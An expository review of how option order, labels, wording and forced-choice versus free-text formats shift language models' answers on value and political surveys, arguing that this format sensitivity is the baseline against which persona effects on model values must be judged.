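# Prompt-format sensitivity as the baseline for judging persona effects on language model values

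## What is measured when a persona seems to change a model's values

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. Because people consult these models and let them act on their behalf, researchers want to know which values the answers express, such as which policies they favour or which outcomes they rank above others. Much like pollsters, they ask many questions and tally the replies. In this literature, "values" means a pattern in those replies, and whether anything deeper lies behind the pattern is a separate dispute.

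A model's answers to questions about values change when its instructions tell it to be a conservative or a villain. They also change when a researcher swaps two options, relabels them, or rewords the question without meaning to alter its sense. Some researchers read the persona's effect as a shift in the model's values, but to support that claim they have to show that the persona did more than these trivial edits do.

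### Three ways of asking

Many studies borrow questionnaires written for people. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reproduces an item from American survey research in which respondents choose what they would most prefer in a job from five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Other questionnaires, such as the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), use ratings. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. The researcher then combines the ratings into a score for each value, such as security or achievement.

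A political proposition is a statement to agree or disagree with. One of Kalton and Schuman's examples is that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. A researcher measuring political leaning would probably score agreement as conservative, and would add up many such items to place the respondent between left and right.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used paired choices instead of ratings. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only one of the two letters. This format is called a forced choice because it allows no neutral answer or refusal. The alternative is to let the model answer in free text and have a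 reader or another model code the stance.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues turn a language model's choices between A and B into a measure of value by fitting what they call a Thurstonian model. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) wanted to place things like handwriting samples on a scale of excellence. People judge the same pair differently on different occasions, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to estimate how far apart the two items lie on the scale. The closer the verdicts are to an even split, the closer together the items are.

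In the version for language models, each outcome x has a utility that varies from one asking to the next. It follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a mean μx and a spread σx. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a share of the normal curve, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce the observed choices over all pairs. The fitted mean is the outcome's elicited utility: a number for each outcome, chosen so that differences between the numbers predict the model's choices.

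Suppose a horse has a utility of 1 and a kayak a utility of 0, both with a spread of 1. Dividing the difference of 1 by √2 gives about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should pick the horse 76% of the time. A gap of 2 raises the share to 92%, and a gap of 3 raises it only to 98%. Because percentages flatten out near 0% and 100% while utilities don't, the same persona effect can look modest in percentages and large in utilities. A persona that raises a choice from 50% to 70% widens the utility gap by 0.74, while one that raises it from 79% to 99%, also 20 points, widens the gap by 2.15.

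The utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the differences unchanged, and doubling every mean and every spread leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged. Thurstone set both by convention, taking one item as the origin and its spread as the unit. So if the kayak scores 1.3 under one persona and 0.9 under another, the difference proves nothing by itself, because the two fits may have different origins and units. Correlating the two whole sets of utilities avoids this problem, but it would miss a persona that made every choice more decisive without changing the ranking or relative gaps, because the correlation would still be perfect.

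Win rates also depend on the spreads. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, constructs three specimens in which B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B exactly as often, even though the gap between one pair is 1.5 times the gap between the other.

### Personas, controls and formats

A persona prompt tells the model who to be or whose views to answer with. It appears either in the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, or in the user's message. It can be as short as "You are Joe Biden", which Mazeika and colleagues put before the choice question. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) uses demographic sketches, such as a 59-year-old professor who is single, has a high income and is out shopping. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a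 paragraph describing a character, such as a mathematician with no patience for creative writing.

The obvious baseline is the default assistant, meaning the model with no persona prompt. But adding a persona both introduces particular content and makes the prompt longer. A control persona, whose content is unrelated to the values being measured, helps separate these effects, because any change it causes comes merely from the added text. Gilg and colleagues use a sentence of this kind, about a love of collecting vintage postcards, at the end of a biography whose other sentences stay fixed. They also gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and refitted its utilities for 200 tasks. The result correlated at 0.975 with the run that had no persona prompt. Because that prompt restates the default, this shows only that a redundant persona has little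 effect, and an irrelevant one might have a different effect.

A format change alters how a question is put (option order, labels, wording, response mode) and is meant to leave its content unchanged. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) distinguishes an option's label, the "A" in front of "Agree", from its content, the word "Agree". The study reversed the contents while the labels still ran upwards from 1, in models trained on varying mixtures of opinion texts. In most cases, this also reversed the direction in which measured agreement changed with the mixture. It is debatable whether this edit leaves the question's content unchanged, because the number on a graded scale also suggests strength of agreement, and the reversal makes the number conflict with the word. Swapping two policy proposals does not raise this doubt, because their labels do not suggest a degree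 of agreement.

### What moves an answer besides the persona

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how far the picks stray from the likeliest word. The same prompt can therefore yield A one time and B the next. Mazeika and colleagues ask most prompts ten times at temperature 1.0. If the true share of A answers is 50%, the share measured from ten answers is typically off by about 16 points. Random sampling is the least troublesome source of variation because asking each prompt more times reduces its effect, as far as the budget allows.

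An order effect is a change in a model's answer caused only by an option's position in the list. A model may favour whichever option is labelled A, or whichever comes last, regardless of content. Because this bias is constant, averaging over repeated runs does not shrink it, and it persists even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely next word. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had three open models stand in for survey respondents from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between policy proposals at temperature zero. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. In the French and Brazilian data, Gemma and Qwen tended to favour option A and Ministral option B, so no single correction would suit all three.

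The standard remedy is order averaging, which means asking each pair in both orders and averaging the two results before fitting utilities. A model that always answers A then comes out at 50–50. Mazeika and colleagues defend this result as correct because, they argue, such a model is indifferent.

Differences between wordings are harder to handle. Two paraphrases can draw different answers, and often neither can be identified as the correct one. Only more paraphrases help; more repetition and order averaging do not. Helm and Priebe split this variation into two parts: a paraphrase can shift all the personas' answers the same way, or it can shift one persona's answers and leave another's unchanged. Their simulated shoppers read that a customer wants a pair of sneakers, or that a customer is after some new trainers, and answer whether the product would interest them. When a persona and the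 default assistant answer the same wording, a shared shift largely cancels out of the difference between them, but a shift specific to one persona remains. The persona-by-wording interaction is the extent to which a persona's measured effect differs from one wording or format to another.

The noise floor is the spread in measured values that format changes and repeated sampling produce while the persona stays the same.

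### One invented item

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a city should spend its spare money on (A) a new bus line or (B) a new library. Over several thousand runs, enough to make chance variation small, the default assistant picks the bus line 60% of the time. When the researcher adds a persona prompt describing a retired schoolteacher, the figure falls to 40%, an apparent shift of 20 points towards the library. When the researcher removes the persona and lists the library first, the figure is also 40%, so reversing the options changes the default assistant's answer as much as adding the persona did.

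It would be too quick to conclude that the persona did nothing. That depends on a case the researcher has not yet tried, the schoolteacher with the library listed first. Here are two ways it could turn out:

| Share picking the bus line | Bus line first | Library first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Schoolteacher, if the effect is stable | 40% | 20% | 30% |
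| Schoolteacher, if only the pull changed | 40% | 60% | 50% |

In the middle row, the persona lowers the bus line's share by 20 points in either order, so option order does not explain the drop, even though the drop is no larger than the order effect. In the bottom row, the average is 50% with or without the persona, and the prompt only changes a bias towards A into a bias towards B. A study that asks in only one order would have only the first column, where the two rows are identical.

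### Split ballots

Survey researchers met this problem long before language models existed. They study it with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample answer different forms of a question. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic recounts the classic case, reported by Donald Rugg in 1941, in which 75% of Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy but only 54% would "forbid" them. The gap does not always appear. In a 1989 experiment about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. The response format can matter just as much as the wording. On a question about jobs, 59.1% of respondents picked accomplishment from a list of five options, but only 21.3% gave a comparable answer when the interviewer offered no list.

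A lesson from survey analysis applies directly to personas. Kalton and Schuman describe how experienced analysts grew wary of raw percentages and instead compared groups, assuming that a question's wording affects every group equally, so its effect cancels out. They find this assumption, which the survey literature calls "form resistant correlation", often reasonable but sometimes false. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement on the closed version of the job question, but this difference disappeared on the open version. When asked about crime, 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame, but only 43.2% disagreed with the reversed statement. Reversing the statement also changed how answers related to education.

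A persona effect is a contrast of this kind, between a persona and the default assistant, and it rests on the same assumption. Survey researchers have to give each form to a random half of their human respondents, because someone who has answered one form may remember it when answering the other. A model can answer both forms under every persona without any memory of the other form, so researchers have less excuse for not checking the assumption.

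### Larger than what, on which scale, across which formats

A claim that a persona changed a model's values requires showing that its effect is large relative to some baseline. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) offers one workable comparison. The study scored simulated participants under three wordings of one demographic persona prompt and under four different persona designs. Rewording moved the score by at most 13.3 percentage points. Changing the design moved it by 3.2 to 24.4 points, and by more than rewording did in all four combinations of model and study. The comparison slightly favors the designs, because the range of four scores tends to be larger than the range of three even when the scores differ only by chance.

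The choice of scale also causes problems. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that scores varied across five versions of each prompt by 9.3% of the mean for PVQ-40 and by 2.5% for decisions in described scenarios, so the noise floor evidently depends on how the model is asked. But a percentage of the mean is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Adding a constant to every elicited utility would change the percentage, so the 9.3% cannot serve as a floor for utilities. Counting changed choices has a different problem. Reversing the order of the options might flip 20% of a model's choices, half in each direction, and leave the overall percentages unchanged.

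For utilities, a better baseline is the cross-format correlation, the correlation between two sets of utilities measured from the same model and persona under two formats. Suppose the default assistant's utilities correlate at 0.95 across two wordings. A persona whose utilities correlate at 0.94 with the default's is then almost no evidence of a change in values. The evil persona that Gilg and colleagues tested had a correlation of −0.146, which seems unlikely to result from rewording alone. Correlations between these extremes are harder to interpret, and the conclusion can depend on whether the researcher's baseline included only changes in option order or also changes in labels, wording and free text.

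## Experiments that change only option order, labels or wording

Option order is the easiest format change to test thoroughly, because a question with three options has only six possible orders and a researcher can try them all. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, did this with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as sex, income and health insurance. They tested 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They recorded the probability that each model gave to "A", "B" and so on as its next word, rather than collecting answers, and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one.

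### The pull towards "A"

Americans' answers split almost evenly on some of these questions, such as their sex, and lopsidedly on others, such as whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model, however, spread its probability over the options about as evenly on one question as on the next, and this evenness differed a great deal between models. This suggests the answers depended more on the model than on the question.

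To measure how much models favor the letter A, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented each question with its options in every possible order, capping the number of orders for long lists and for OpenAI's models. The labels always stayed in the order A, B, C. A model that ignores the labels should pick "A" with an average probability of 1/k on a question with k options, because each option is labeled "A" equally often. The A-bias is the average probability of "A" minus 1/k. With two options, it ranges from −0.5 for a model that never picks "A" to 0.5 for one that always does. Every model showed a substantial bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training a model to follow instructions did not reduce it.

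Averaging the same runs by option instead of by letter extends order averaging to longer lists. For base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, the averaged answers were almost perfectly even across the options on every question. Averaging does not force this result, because a lean towards one option can survive it. For example, if a model gives "male" 80% when it is option A and 30% when it is option B, the average is 55%, which cancels the large pull towards A but keeps a small lean towards "male".

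Instruction-tuned models moved further from an even split, but mostly not towards the census answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its averaged answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. A model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split is arguably a sensible reply to questions about them. The experiment is better evidence about the strength of the bias than about values.

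### Letter or position

The letter A normally comes first, so a preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for the top of the list. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the position of the letter A, the preference for it persisted. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a related result by Zheng and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Removing the letters cut an index of how unevenly the models treated the options from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B, a smaller open model. So the letters account for most of the bias in GPT-3.5 and about half of it in Falcon-7B.

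Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on people's values, and repeated each version 25 times. All nine favoured the last option. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, picked the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. But the options were always numbered in ascending order, so the last option also had the highest number, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of number.

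*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that under several option orders, Gemma 12B and Mistral 7B gave fixed responses to three-option opinion questions that seemed to depend little on what the question asked, although there were only 13 such questions.

If models shared people's response biases, researchers could use the same corrections as pollsters. People tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models have humanlike biases by reversing the options, exchanging "forbid" for "allow" and adding typing errors, among other edits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues summarise that work as finding that the models' biases were generally unlike those of humans. Some answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's, and typing errors that people ignore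 also changed the models' answers. Rupprecht and colleagues extended the design and also found that typing errors affected answers, with wrong characters having a larger effect than two swapped letters.

The pollsters' corrections are therefore unlikely to carry over, and a researcher has to measure the order effect in the model under study.

### Format shifts compared with countries

Reversing a scale still changed the answers of larger models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion polls to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Each question had four graded answers. For "How important is religion in your life?", 1 meant "Very important" and 4 meant "Not at all important", or the reverse. A second comparison varied whether the model had to reply with the number alone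 or the full text of the option. The temperature was zero, so random sampling should have contributed little to any differences.

Khan and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. All five models' answers changed significantly when only the format changed, and the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions.

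On a four-point scale, neighbouring answers are 0.33 apart, so 0.114 is about a third of one step. A model shifts that much if about one in three of its answers moves one step in the same direction. A model that replied "2" to every question would move from the second answer to the third whenever the scale was reversed, a shift nearly three times the 0.114 yardstick.

Differences between countries are about as large as the effect of reversing the scale, so reversing it could change which country a model appears to match. This matters for claims that a model thinks like a Brazilian and not like a Japanese person. We can learn much less from this comparison about how models differ from individual people, because a national average hides most of the disagreement within a country, and Khan and colleagues did not reverse the scale for a human sample to see how far people's answers would move.

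A shift of 0.114 does not put every persona effect in doubt, because a persona that moved answers by 0.5 would have a much larger effect. Even a smaller effect could be real if reversing the scale moved the persona's and the default assistant's answers equally. The experiment did not test this because it did not compare personas across formats.

Khan and colleagues describe their effect size as the difference between two average answers, but the formula they print first multiplies each average by its share of the sample. If they used that formula and the shares were equal, the reported format effects are half the actual differences, and an effect of 0.114 corresponds to a shift of 0.228.

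Smaller models' answers can shift even more. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports an average difference of about 0.20, also on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer scale was flipped for versions of Phi-3-mini, a model of about 3.5 billion parameters. These versions imitated demographic groups, but the order effects did not differ systematically between the two methods of imitation, which suggests that the underlying model caused them.

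Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, similarly used differences between human populations to judge the effect of a model's decoding setting, which controls how it picks each word. On World Values Survey questions, the mean squared difference between national averages was 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. A small Mistral model that reasoned before answering differed from American respondents by 0.022 when it sampled its words at random, but by 0.188 when it always took the likeliest word. The wording and options were identical in both cases, so a researcher comparing the two results could mistake the effect of the decoding setting for a difference in values.

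### Rewording the question

A paraphrase can change a question's meaning in ways that swapping two options cannot, so experiments that paraphrase questions need to check that the versions are equivalent. A comparison with human answers also helps, because people do not always answer paraphrases alike either.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collected 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. These sites ask voters about policies and tell them which party fits best. The researchers added three paraphrases of each statement, plus one version with an added "not" and one with the opposite meaning but no "not". They used six instructions to ask for a verdict on each statement, such as whether the model agrees or whether the statement is favourable or detrimental. They also reversed the order of the two answer words within each instruction.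 They sampled 30 replies to every prompt to tell a real lean from chance.

They measured agreement between versions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A consistent respondent would flip its answer when a statement is negated, and so would score close to −1. The last column below gives the share of statements on which the model took the same side under all six instructions.

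| Respondent | Kappa, paraphrase | Kappa, negation | Same side under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | 57.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | 74.8% |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | not tested |

Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as well as the students did but handled negation much worse. The students were not perfect at negation either, which fits Kalton and Schuman's finding that reversing a statement about crime changed how many people blamed the individual. GPT-3.5 did only moderately well on paraphrases but was the most consistent across instructions. A single figure for a model's "prompt sensitivity" would hide these differences, and a study that checks only paraphrases of the statement could miss a large effect of the instruction around it.

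Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model had passed every test. The larger models still sided more often with left-wing parties on these statements, while also supporting law and order and taking no clear position on migration. So an overall lean can remain after unstable answers are removed. They conclude that researchers can reliably claim such a lean only for models with at least 20 billion parameters, because the smaller ones gave too few stable answers.

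Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, provide the strongest evidence that models' stated values are not mostly noise. They wrote more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics with the help of GPT-4, and had people check that the paraphrases meant the same thing. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when a model gives the answers the same probabilities for every paraphrase, and about 0.46 when it switches completely between two options. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent across paraphrases as the human participants, or more so. Moore and colleagues contrast this result with Röttger and colleagues' earlier finding that a few models were fairly inconsistent.

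Inconsistency varied widely by topic. When Llama 3 answered several related questions about euthanasia, its inconsistency was about 0.4, close to the maximum, while for women's rights it was 0. Human participants' inconsistency varied in the same way. A persona study that uses settled topics will therefore find a low noise floor, and it would be a mistake to apply that floor to abortion or immigration.

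Base models scored as more consistent than the assistants built from them, but that alone doesn't count in their favour, because a model that splits every question 50–50 is perfectly consistent by this measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' averaged answers were close to 50–50.

### How items flip while averages hold

Moore and colleagues' result is less at odds with Khan and colleagues' than it seems, partly because some studies look at single answers and others at totals. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) gives a useful way to separate the two. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness in how often a model picks each letter is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew is how unevenly the model picks letters on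 those questions alone.

A model might answer 1,000 policy questions, each with a conservative and a liberal option, and change its choice on 200 of them when the order is reversed. On 120 of these, it picks the first option in both orders, and on the other 80 it picks the second. It therefore gives 120 conservative answers to these 200 questions when the conservative option always comes first, and 80 when it always comes second. Reversing the order changes one answer in five but moves the total number of conservative answers by only 40, or 4 percentage points.

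A model's overall score can stay the same when the option order is reversed, even if the model always picks the first option. Suppose a questionnaire has 200 questions and lists the conservative option first on half of them and the liberal option first on the other half. Reversing the options on every question turns 100 conservative answers into liberal ones and 100 liberal answers into conservative ones, so the overall score does not change.

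In real data too, reordering the options can change individual answers while barely moving the overall result. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model that could answer a question or choose an "unknown" option. Using one fixed order instead of all three misstated the model's overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points, although its answers to 7.8% of the items changed with option position alone. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved an overall stance measure from 0.570 to 0.584.

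On graded scales, many changes in answers are small. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers on 56.3% of World Values Survey questions. But on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it.

Two influential studies from 2023 rely on averages of this kind. Santurkar and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with American demographic groups, and Durmus and colleagues, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared them with countries. Both teams reordered the options as a check and found their overall conclusions largely unchanged, which is plausible given the arithmetic above.

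Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reanalysed the surveys used in both studies and found that models tended to look most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, both before and after averaging over option orders. So the ranking of groups was stable, but it mostly reflected how evenly each group's answers were spread. Many of the differences between models, however, disappeared after averaging.

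Rankings of models can nevertheless be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible courses of action and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. The models kept broadly the same order while their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This suggests that "model X is more traditional than model Y" is a safer claim than "model X is 60% traditional", although the study doesn't isolate the effect of format, because changing the topic also changes the content.

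Persona studies make claims about both a model's overall leaning and its views on particular policies. A finding that a persona moves a model to the right across hundreds of items can hold even if format changes flip many individual answers, provided that the flips cancel out. But a finding that the persona changed the model's view on one policy is unreliable if a format change alone can flip that answer.

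### Larger and newer models

Sensitivity seems to fall with model size. In Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment, after an edit, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro often reproduced their original answer distribution exactly on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B did so on fewer than 5%. Moore and colleagues found an order bias in most of their models below 34 billion parameters but not in the larger ones.

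The contrast in exact matches probably exaggerates the difference in robustness between small and large models, because small models also answer more randomly. If a model picks one option 60% of the time and another 40%, two batches of 25 answers will have identical counts only about 12% of the time, even when the question is unchanged, while a model that always gives the same answer will match every time. Rupprecht and colleagues measured this randomness separately and found more of it in small models, so part of the robustness gap comes from repeated sampling rather than format. Even the largest models remained sensitive to paraphrases, and combining a paraphrase with a reversed scale affected eight of the nine models more than any single edit did.

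More recent models look very stable on questions with right answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on the American law school admission test. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of items, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. The small models' changes were as likely to help as to hurt, so their accuracy stayed almost the same.

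The same stability may not extend to value questions. GPT-5 answered nearly 99% of the law school items correctly, which left almost no room for option order to change its results. *Bits or permutations?* cites work by Tamba on four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Contested value questions have no right answer that would keep the model on one option when the order changes.

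There is less direct evidence on newer models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models give way to users' opinions, includes checks of option order. Order mattered in 20 of 90 comparisons, and most of those came from gpt-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5. That model leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly, but towards the last by 23.3 points when it had to say yes or no, so a correction estimated in one response format would have made the bias in the other worse.

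Apart from model size, sensitivity to option order seems to depend on how close the model is to being undecided. *Bits or permutations?* reports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top choices, and Moore and colleagues' results on controversial topics fit that idea. If it is right, a persona that leaves a model less certain about an issue will also make it more sensitive to order, and a noise floor measured only on the default assistant will be too low.

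## Experiments that lift the forced choice

The experiments described so far changed the order, labels or wording of a question but still made the model pick from a list. People seldom use language models that way. They ask for advice or a blog post, and the model can hedge, argue both sides or decline. A persona effect that shows up only when the model has to pick from a list is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so researchers have tried removing the forced choice.

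### The Political Compass without a forced choice

Much of this work follows *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers.

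Röttger and colleagues first dropped the forced choice. They showed ten models each proposition with its four options, at temperature zero, and counted a reply as valid if it picked exactly one option. Neither version of GPT-4 gave any valid replies, and GPT-3.5 gave at most one. Llama 2's rate of valid replies ranged from 6.5% to 45.2%, depending on model size. An early Mistral 7B had the highest rate, at 75.8%.

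Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. Only 6% were outright refusals. In 95% the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but 63% went on to argue both sides and 22% argued for one side. So some of the replies counted as missing did favor one side.

The next test used four ways of forcing an answer, from a plain instruction to reply only with the label to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 now gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still gave almost none. Llama 2 gave valid answers under the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. These figures count valid answers, so they don't show whether a threat changed the side a model took. Missing answers also make scores harder to compare, because two prompts that get answers to different propositions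 produce scores based on different questionnaires.

Only Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 answered often enough for the remaining tests. Röttger and colleagues worded the opening question in ten ways, asking for the model's "view", its "opinion" and so on. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but within it they moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. This movement is measured between the two wordings with the most distant results, so two wordings picked at random would usually differ by less.

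Finally, the researchers removed the list of answer options. They asked the model for a blog post, a contribution to a debate, a reply to a reporter and seven similar texts, and had GPT-4 code each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. The prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, but it could do so in its own words. The table gives the number of propositions, out of 62, on which the stance reversed.

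| Reversal | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Between some of the ten wordings, multiple choice | 14 | 23 |
| Between some of the ten settings, free text | 10 | 13 |
| Mostly agrees in multiple choice, mostly disagrees in free text | 23 | 19 |

In the last row, no proposition went the other way, whereas random instability would produce some reversals in each direction. One possible cause is an order effect. Röttger and colleagues' example prompt lists the disagreeing options first and the agreeing ones last, and they did not vary the order. All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option. If the same bias affected these results, averaging over option orders would have narrowed the gap.

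Another possible cause is that these models tend to disagree when they write prose. In a hand-coded sample of 200 texts, 79% disagreed with the proposition. This tendency would also explain why free text looks slightly more stable than multiple choice, because a model that disagrees with nearly everything rarely contradicts itself. Whatever the cause, the counts describe two models from 2023 and are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current ones.

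### Personas with and without the list

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, added personas to the same design. They combined the 62 propositions with 21 demographic descriptions and 20 instructions, half of which included the list of answers, and collected 156,240 answers from six fairly small open models. When the list was included, naming a political orientation moved almost every model's position on the chart, often substantially, while naming an age or a nationality produced no significant shift.

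To measure the distance between the two formats, they took the shares of replies that agreed, disagreed or did neither in each format, added up the absolute differences and halved the sum. Suppose a persona agrees 80% of the time and disagrees 20% when given the list, but in free text agrees 30%, disagrees 50% and takes no side 20%. The distance is half of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5.

This distance varied substantially with the persona, which is a persona-by-wording interaction. It was much smaller for left-leaning personas than for others, and for Llama 3 it was larger under the "far right" persona than under no persona. It is harder to say how much of the interaction comes from changed stances, because the measure weights a move from "agree" to "neither" the same as a move from "agree" to "disagree".

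Wright and colleagues also examined the models' reasons. They grouped sentences of similar meaning from about 70,000 free-text replies and discarded groups that contained no argument. This left 584 recurring justifications, which they call tropes, such as the claim that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. On social questions, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right personas alike. Wright and colleagues conclude that comparing stances alone can hide similarities in what the models write.

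That is probably right, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds. The grouping kept supporting and opposing replies separate, so any justification that two personas share comes from replies on the same side of the proposition. A justification also counts as shared even if it appears in only one reply under each persona. The overlap therefore shows that a far-right persona sometimes argues the same case as a far-left one, but not how often.

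### Surveys of culture and voting

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, argue that closed questions understate how well models reflect different cultures. They had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answer as a married, educated 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. They asked ten World Values Survey questions in four forms: the standard scale, the reversed scale, free text with an instruction to take a clear stance, and free text with an invitation to "feel free to express yourself". They compared the answers with those of real respondents.

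The freest form often did best on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. It beat the standard scale for three of the five models with the German persona in English, and for all five with the same persona in German. But partial credit favours moderate answers. On a ten-point scale, a reply of 5 is never more than five steps off, so it always scores at least 44%. If the free-text answers are noncommittal and the coder places them near the middle, the score rises without the model representing German values any better. The count of exact matches doesn't have this bias, and on that count the freest form did not beat the standard scale for any model with the German persona in English.

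(The results for Bangladesh are hard to use. For every model, the Bengali scores in the last three forms repeat the English scores in the first three, which looks like a copying error.)

Kabir and colleagues also found that some free-text replies contained no stance to code. This happened in about 5% of cases for the German persona, 5% to 7% for the American one, and never for the Bangladeshi or Philippine ones. They suspect that the reticence reflects the values of secular, individualist societies, but four countries are few for such a claim. The result still suggests that a persona can change how often a model takes a side as well as which side it takes.

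Writing an answer is also harder than recognising one. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, list this difficulty among the things that make cultural prompting hard to interpret. When Kabir and colleagues gave the models a second questionnaire in Bengali, the free-text replies were thin and their scores often correlated negatively with the real scores. Such a gap may reflect skill in Bengali more than values.

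A larger comparison suggests that free text by itself adds little stability. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) tested eight ways of getting a survey answer out of a model, using ten models, four political surveys and 32 million simulated answers. Each prompt described a real respondent, and the model had to predict that person's answer. The study varied whether the options had letters and whether their order was reversed, then measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The table shows three of the eight methods by model size in billions of parameters.

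| Method | 1–3B | 7–8B | 32–70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of the first word | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Allow only the listed options as output | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the same model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

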